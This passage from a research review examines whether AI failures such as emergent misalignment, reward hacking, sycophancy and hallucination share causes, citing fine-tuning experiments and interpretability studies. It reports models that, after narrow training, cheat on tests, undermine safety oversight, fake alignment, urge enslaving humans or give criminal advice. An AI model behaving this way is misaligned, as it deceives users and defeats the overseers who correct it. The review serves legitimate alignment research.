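Even with a good control, the experiment shows only that a particular set of training examples changed both behaviours. The model may learn more from those examples than the intended failure, since flattering answers may also be wordy and overconfident. A link created in an experiment also may not explain failures in released models. Training on insecure code can make a model lie, but a released model that lies may have learned to do so another way.

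### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some of these answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous or illegal advice. The fine-tuned models also did worse on TruthfulQA and were more likely to deceive.

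The team first reported the effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind. The effect is stronger in more capable models, so a lack of capability cannot explain it. After the same kind of training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models hardly ever did. These rates come from a small set of selected questions, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

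Three controls help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Harmful compliance and malice can therefore occur separately, but this comparison does not show whether training in compliance also increases sycophancy or hallucination.

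Training data can cause misalignment without containing anything harmful in itself. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it generate number sequences. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included 666 and 911. The trained model was again misaligned, most of all when a question had the same format as the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues got a similar effect by training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training on popular ones.

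Emergent misalignment also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that average harmlessness scores after fine-tuning could range from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in these scores, so the pattern depends partly on the original model and partly on the training data. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers produced some, so part of the change probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

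### Bad advice and reward hacking

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the matching correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in versions of the model without safety training.

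Reinforcement learning produced it too, when a grader rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Examples written by another model might carry traces of that model's bad character, as the evil numbers apparently did, but o3-mini had no such examples to copy because it received only a numerical reward.

The resulting models misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice and more incorrect answers. If one general tendency to misbehave were responsible, the models should differ mainly in how much they misbehave overall, rather than in which failures they show more.

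Reward hacking had narrower effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that cheated on programming tests, and also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat by itself during reinforcement learning. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test, which looks for malice and for advice to do illegal or unethical things. More specific tests did find changes:

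| Failure tested | GPT-4o trained to cheat | o3-mini that learned to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently answering questions that need a tool it doesn't have | Increased | Increased |
| Undermining safety oversight to do better on a task | Increased | Increased |
| Inventing facts about events after its training data ends | Increased | Did not increase |

These are among the few experimental results that connect reward hacking to hallucination. The o3-mini comparison is especially good because the control used the same programming tasks and differed only in having a grader that caught the cheating. Answering confidently without the necessary tool is hallucination by most definitions, so cheating increased one kind of hallucination in both models and another kind only in GPT-4o. The difference could come from the models or from how they learned to cheat.

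### Reversal and hidden misalignment

The broad effect of training on insecure code was easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o for 35 more steps of four examples each, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. They report full suppression after about 200 examples. Health advice has nothing to do with programming, so its effect suggests that many of the bad behaviours depend on something they share. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and in a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

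*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. One model, trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, answered ordinary questions normally but sometimes gave harmful answers to questions about fishing.

| Training | Cue added to the question | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
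|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | A request to format the answer as Python text | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chat examples | The same request | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

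Retraining worked much better than mixing good data with bad, leaving very little misalignment after 10,000 examples. The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' control, in which a legitimate request seemed to prevent the problem. It mostly did in GPT-4o, where the misalignment rate with the cue was 0.3%, but GPT-4.1 was still misaligned under certain conditions. The reliability of a finding of no spillover therefore depends on the range of prompts tested.

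### Reward hacking in realistic training

A model may learn to cheat while a company is training it to program, even though companies don't deliberately train their models on insecure code. Anthropic studied this case in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to game its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors, pretend to be aligned and undermine safety research that the experimenters asked it to help with. Further training on human preferences improved its behaviour in chat but not in programming, much as Dubiński and colleagues would expect.

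These effects seem broader than those found at OpenAI, but the two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Wang and colleagues' main test would not detect a model that only undermines oversight, but their more specific tests showed an increase in that behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the basic result in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways of cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, including scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. None of these directly tests for hallucination, so the experiment supports a link between cheating and other misconduct more than one between cheating and factual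 unreliability.

### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's most effective remedy was inoculation prompting, which in this case meant telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. Tan and colleagues describe the general method, which is to request the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leave out the request when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

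The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers afterwards. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit. Wichers and colleagues found in another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, that instructions which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly tend to prevent it better.

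Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The earlier example of the bluffer and the careful character illustrates how this could work. One flattering answer raised the probability that the assistant was a bluffer from 10% to 53%. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for flattery and both characters would comply 90% of the time. The answer then doesn't distinguish them, so the probability stays at 10% and the rate of invented facts at 9.5%. If the prompt forbids flattery, and the bluffer flatters anyway 30% of the time but the careful character only 1%, a flattering answer raises the bluffer's probability to 77% and the rate of invented facts to 40%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found the corresponding pattern for cheating, with strict warnings against it producing more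 misalignment and permission producing much less.

If the link between cheating and other misconduct depends on what cheating implies about the assistant, it should be possible to break the link by changing the model's beliefs about cheating. Jose and Stastny tried this by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126. A model's stated view of a behaviour therefore appears to be a poor guide to how that behaviour will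 generalise. By contrast, a permissive prompt during training kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

But inoculation does not always work. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When the test prompts included the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In some other experiments, harmless instructions and even instructions with the opposite meaning also brought out misbehaviour. Inoculation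 therefore seems to confine the broader change to certain contexts more than it prevents it.

### Training in errors, warmth and sycophancy

Most of these experiments begin with insecure code, bad advice or cheating. Fewer begin with the everyday failures, and their results are more mixed.

Training on wrong answers can make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), training Llama-3.1-8B on wrong mathematics lowered its score on one test of honesty under pressure from 56.9 to 34.3, and training it on wrong medical answers lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0. On a second test, about disinformation, training on bad code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics did not lower it. Some of the decline could be the trained behaviour itself, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers may keep giving them in other tests.

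Training a model to be warm can increase both its errors and its sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses. The models' error rates on practical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although they did as well as before on standard tests. They stated more inaccurate facts, gave more wrong medical advice, and were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Both failures increased even though the models were not trained to be wrong or to agree, which fits the hypothesis that rewards for pleasing answers cause both.

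Training models to be sycophantic had little effect on other failures. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families on sycophantic answers. They then measured misconceptions on TruthfulQA, compliance with harmful requests, lying about facts, and misaligned answers to open questions like those Betley and colleagues used. None of these measures rose by as much as 5 percentage points. The models did become more sensitive to cues that a prompt came from a researcher instead of an ordinary user, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the four.

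This counts against the idea that training in any one failure produces the others. It also counts against the over-compliance explanation, which predicts that a model trained to give in to users' opinions should give in to harmful requests too. It is compatible with the warmth result if a tendency to please users causes both sycophancy and errors, because sycophancy itself would then not have to cause errors.

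The evidence has limits, though. One of the sycophancy datasets was political, and agreeing with someone's politics is a milder fault than putting a security flaw in their program. The open questions were also in the standard form, which Dubiński and colleagues showed can miss misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training data. An increase of a few points could still matter if it occurred in millions of conversations.

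### A matrix of 24 traits

Experiments that train in only one failure cannot show whether its side effects are unusual. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026) therefore induced 24 traits one at a time and measured how each affected all the others. The traits include sycophancy, overconfidence, power-seeking, cooperation and willingness to help with harmful requests, but not hallucination, unfaithful reasoning or reward hacking.

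They used Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced traits with an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They did not use every method on every model. An AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 on at least 100 test questions per trait.

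Hunter and colleagues define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = score of B after inducing A − score of B before

To score a trait, they convert each rating s into log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101, much like the earlier log conversion of benchmark scores. They then average the results over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation, so a spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation.

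A typical side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended effect. For each of 237 successful runs, Hunter and colleagues divided the average change in the other traits by the change in the target trait, and the median ratio was 0.27. The average ignores direction, so opposite changes don't cancel out and random variation makes it larger. Stronger training on the target tended to produce larger side effects.

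Much of the spillover also had little to do with the chosen trait. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. For supervised fine-tuning, they could predict how training in trait A would affect trait B just by averaging the effects of all the other traits on B. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual effects. Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user whatever they trained it to do. These changes moved it towards its pretrained version, as if further training were undoing some of its post-training. Neutral examples, chosen to teach no particular trait, shifted it in similar directions but by less.

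### Agreement across models, and weak symmetry

Spillover was similar across models. A model's spillover correlated with that of the other two models at 0.83 for instructions in the prompt, 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. Changing the method usually mattered more than changing the model, since spillover from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning on the same model correlated at only 0.42.

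That agreement is weaker evidence of a common structure inside the models than it seems, because all three learned from the same example answers, and any unintended pattern in those answers would affect all of them. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, without targeting any trait. The Llama model's traits moved towards those of Qwen3-8B, and the shifts had a correlation of 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. With answers from another model, Nemotron, the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance.

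If a single mechanism produced failures A and B, training a model in either one should also increase the other. With reinforcement learning, the effect of training in B on A predicted the effect of training in A on B fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18. For example, training in spitefulness increased power-seeking by 0.43, but training in power-seeking increased spitefulness by only 0.12.

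Drift could hide a symmetrical link. Suppose that inducing trait A truly raises trait B by 0.3, and vice versa, but that any fine-tuning also raises B by 0.5 and lowers A by 0.6. The measured effect of A on B would be 0.8, and that of B on A would be −0.3. Reinforcement learning may teach fewer unintended lessons, because it rewards the model's own answers instead of supplying another model's. The low figure for fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out shared mechanisms, but it does mean that one-way experiments, which include nearly all the work on emergent misalignment, are a poor guide to the reverse effect.

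Training models to have good traits sometimes had bad side effects. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and it reduced agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts the rise in harmful compliance, but drift probably contributes to it, since training on other traits already raised harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B by 0.56 on average. The result fits less well with the idea that models inherit bundles of traits from human characters, because cooperative people tend to be kinder. Across the whole matrix, correlations between traits in people predicted spillover only weakly, at 0.32. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction but leaves much unexplained.

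### Three clusters and the place of sycophancy

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits for each model, using its 73 to 89 altered versions as the sample. They first subtracted each method's average effect, which removes much of the drift. Three factors accounted for about half the variance and were nearly the same in all three models.

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
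|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Petrova and Burden found a single factor across released models, with high loadings for both sycophancy and honesty. Here the two traits load mainly on different factors. Differences in developers' safety work may make failures correlate across released models, and altered copies of one model don't have those differences. But the two studies cover different traits, and the rotation used here can divide one broad factor into several, so the results may disagree less than the number of factors suggests.

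In all three models, sycophancy was associated mainly with grandiosity and power-seeking, which is surprising because one might expect a flatterer to be agreeable and caring. The AI judge may have contributed to this, because flattery and boasting are both effusive and the judge could be responding to that shared style. A second judge gave very similar ratings, but it used the same instructions and might have the same weakness.

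This grouping may not conflict with Baek and colleagues' finding that training a model to be sycophantic has few side effects. Their tests covered misconceptions, lies, harmful requests and malicious answers, and a model could become more boastful without doing worse on most of these. The loadings also combine all the runs, most of which targeted some other trait. They show that sycophancy tends to rise and fall with narcissism when someone alters a model, but not that making a model sycophantic makes it narcissistic.

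## Evidence from inside the models

Training experiments can show that two failures change together, but not whether they depend on the same parts of the model. Researchers can look for those parts in open models, where they can read and change any number the model computes as it runs. The most direct evidence on shared causes is a tiny set of neurons that seems to promote hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance. Two later studies examined neurons chosen in the same way, but neither retested the effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

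### Neurons, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network of thousands of neurons then transforms the result. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given token.

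Most concepts don't have a neuron to themselves, so researchers also look for directions, which are patterns across the whole hidden state. The usual method compares averages:

direction for a behaviour = average hidden state with the behaviour − average hidden state without it

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a behaviour from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but not that the model uses this information. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations while the model writes. Researchers can add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state or make certain neurons more active.

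### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination in six open models. They asked each model trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. For the words that stated the answer, they then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

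contribution of a neuron = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the layer's total output vector

Next, they used these contributions to train a probe to recognise false answers. It had to distinguish them from both true answers and filler such as "The answer is", so that it wouldn't select neurons that are active in all text. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights forced nearly all of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which were more active during false answers, are the H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly by testing how well the model still answered trivia with these neurons switched off, which favours neurons that aren't needed to recall facts.

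The H-Neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. The table gives the probe's accuracy at detecting false answers and, in brackets, the accuracy of a probe that used the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
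| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The last column covers questions such as who manufactures a medicine whose name the researchers invented. On these questions, the H-Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than randomly chosen neurons, although Gao and colleagues describe the H-Neurons' advantage as consistent.

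They then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by a factor between 0 (switched off) and 3, and measured four kinds of compliance:

| Test | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Accepting a false premise, such as that cats have feathers |
| FaithEval | Basing an answer on false information in the prompt |
| Sycophancy | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one after the user expresses doubt |
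| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information in response to a prompt designed to defeat safeguards |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. However, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on FalseQA and Jailbreak, and Gemma-3-4B's compliance on the sycophancy test rose and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes a model into states that did not occur in training, where its behaviour is hard to predict.

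The H-Neurons paper concludes that the neurons encode over-compliance rather than false facts. This is the most direct internal evidence for a shared mechanism, because the researchers chose the neurons using only trivia questions, but scaling them also changed how models responded to users who expressed doubt and to dangerous requests. However, they compared H-Neurons with random neurons only for detection, not for scaling. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also confuse a model enough to make it abandon right answers, although confusion is a less convincing explanation of why compliance falls when H-Neurons are turned off. The FaithEval result is also ambiguous, since the prompt asks for an answer based on the supplied information, and using it is arguably what the user wants.

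More importantly, none of the four tests measures over-refusal. If switching off the neurons makes a model refuse and contradict users indiscriminately, it should also refuse more harmless requests and reject more true premises. The tests would not detect this, so they cannot distinguish better judgement from a general tendency to refuse and disagree.

Gao and colleagues also traced the H-Neurons back to pretraining. Probes built on the finished models also detected false answers in the corresponding pretrained models, and post-training had changed the H-Neurons less than most other neurons. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining. It doesn't show that sycophancy begins there too, because post-training could leave a neuron unchanged and still alter when it activates or how it affects later layers.

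### Tests of the H-Neurons claim

If hallucination had a single mechanism, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, finance, science, everyday morality and security flaws in code. On the kind of task they were trained on, the probes rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random right one 78.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On other kinds, the figure fell to 56.3%. Probes transferred better between law and science, scoring about 70% in each direction.

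Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and several of the tasks ask for a label instead of a fact. The finance task, for example, asks the model to classify the sentiment of a sentence. If most of a model's errors on a two-label task involve the same label, a probe can predict errors just by detecting when the model is about to give that label. The same probe could then do worse than chance on another task. This might explain why one probe trained on code ranked wrong moral judgements above right ones only 21% of the time.

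*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026), a replication limited to factual questions, found much better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe trained on trivia ranked wrong biomedical answers above right ones 86.8% of the time. Detection also worked within each of three question sets, both in this model and in a medical version of it, though weakly on one set (63% and 61%). The two studies are compatible if the neurons detect errors of factual recall but not errors in general.

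The effects of scaling were much smaller. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the chosen neurons in three models, and the error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found significant effects, but still small ones:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, unchanged | Chosen neurons off | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
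|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons affect behaviour. However, interfering with random neurons moved accuracy by 1.4 and 1.8 points, about as much as interfering with the chosen ones did (2.4 and 0.9 points). Switching off the "hallucination neurons" also made the models less accurate, possibly because the scoring treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a model that stopped guessing would lose accuracy even though it hallucinated less, but so would a model that forgot facts. Distinguishing the two would require separate counts of wrong answers and refusals.

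The replication also found that the chosen neurons are not unique. Of the 22 selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three question sets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The penalty that keeps the list short makes this likely, because the probe needs only one of two neurons that are nearly always active together, and which one it selects depends on small differences in the data. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the data, the selections overlapped by 45% to 69% on average, depending on the question set. No neuron was selected for all three sets.

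Close substitutes undermine the idea that a few particular neurons are the source of hallucination. They don't undermine the original scaling experiment in the same way, because scaling a neuron affects the answer only through that neuron's own output, whatever else is correlated with it. Both later studies measured only factual accuracy, so the claim that the same neurons promote sycophancy and harmful compliance still depends on the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

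### Why separability is weak evidence of separate causes

Other researchers have used internal evidence to argue the opposite, that behaviours with the same name have different mechanisms. Much of this evidence consists of probes that can distinguish the behaviours. With hidden states of 4,000 numbers, a probe can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, for about 4,000 typical examples. Testing the probe on new examples catches this overfitting. But even a probe that passes this test may not be evidence of different mechanisms, because the hidden state contains so much information about the prompt and the answer that a probe can detect almost any consistent difference between two sets of text. For example, a probe could easily distinguish sycophancy in French from sycophancy in English, although the same tendency might cause both.

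Geometric evidence has a similar weakness. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, since the standard deviation is 1/√4,000. Two directions should therefore be nearly at right angles by default, so a high similarity is more informative than a low one.

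Selective steering is better evidence. If strengthening the direction for A increases A and leaves B unchanged, the two behaviours don't depend on a single mechanism at that point in the model. They could still share an earlier cause. One reward in training could have strengthened two separate mechanisms, or something in an earlier layer could activate both.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) combined all three kinds of evidence. It compared sycophantic agreement (accepting a false claim), genuine agreement (accepting a true one) and exaggerated praise for the user. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and agrees. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

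In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first, and whether the claim is true only later. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. This is partly due to the design, because the researchers added praise to both true and false answers, which removed any tendency for praise and agreement to occur together.

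They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

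Pushing a model towards agreement hardly made it more flattering, which is convincing evidence that a single mechanism for pleasing the user does not control both behaviours.

The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement is less certain, because a single control for agreement could have produced both steering results. Before steering, the models accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Increasing agreement in general would therefore have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement near its maximum. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered genuine agreement downwards, and reducing agreement in general would also have lowered it while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

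Their test on harder questions is more useful, because the unsteered model accepted misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering genuine agreement still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour, and the ratio for sycophantic agreement was 4.5. In long conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, the results were mixed. Steering with the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two increased the number of times it changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

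Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" with one direction, which is possible even if the behaviours are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them. Steering several failures at once therefore does not prove that they share a mechanism.

### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead of by what the model says. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They ran each situation with a neutral prompt too, and subtracted the activations from that run to remove the effect of the situation.

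From layer 14 onwards, a probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy on new examples. An AI judge that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but the judge still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing among five conditions. The judge recognised approval-seeking answers 72% of the time and conflict-avoiding ones only 18.7%. The probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since the three modes came from different instructions and the model has to represent its instructions to follow them.

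A second experiment replaced the instructions with situations that invited each mode. The probe still reached 96.7% accuracy, but it could have relied on differences in the situations' wording. A better test is to train a probe with instructions and apply it without them. Its accuracy was poor at first, but reached 81.7% at one layer after the researchers corrected for a constant difference between the two settings. Guessing among the three modes would give 33%, so the model seems to represent something about the kind of pressure it faces.

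The intervention results point towards a shared mechanism more than three separate ones. Adding eight mode-specific directions to the neutral model reproduced 98% of the behavioural change for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic model changed its output less than 7% as much as disabling the whole layer did, so other parts of the model could evidently produce the same behaviour. The three modes shared a dominant direction and used mostly the same attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, but none mattered specifically for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. A single tendency to agree, expressed in three styles, would explain these results about as well as three kinds of sycophancy would.

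### Persona vectors

Sycophancy and hallucination can also be treated as character traits, as the persona hypothesis suggests. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this called persona vectors. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For each trait, researchers write five pairs of system prompts, one to induce the trait and the other to suppress it. They run 20 questions under every prompt, then subtract the average hidden state under the suppressing prompts from the average under the inducing prompts. The resulting vector strengthens the trait when added to the model's activations and weakens it when subtracted.

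Izawa and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two models, and for three harmless or merely annoying personas: humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). In each model, the same three attention heads in a single layer made unusually large contributions to all six vectors. Steering only those heads brought out the traits and damaged the text's coherence less than steering the whole hidden state.

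The heads contribute as clearly to humour as to evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so they are more likely to control style and character in general than to be a common source of bad behaviour. This is compatible with the persona hypothesis, but it doesn't show that evil, sycophancy and hallucination tend to occur together.

Hallucination also differed from the other traits in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering it worked best at attention layer 19 instead of layer 20, and it was the only trait for which steering lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by more than 0.5%. However, the prompts for this trait ask the model to make things up, and a model that invents facts to play a role may not be in the same internal state as one that gets a birthday wrong.

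### Shared components in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more natural test because nobody instructs the model to play a villain. If training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice both produce general misconduct, they might do so through the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that Soligo and colleagues had already found similar directions in separately trained models in 2025 and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

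In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads shared by misaligned models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they calculated a direction for misalignment and ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved the original model in that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would have been about 1 in 1,000.

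They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, and the selected heads had a bigger effect than any of the ten random sets tested for each copy. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Putting their activity from one copy into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred.

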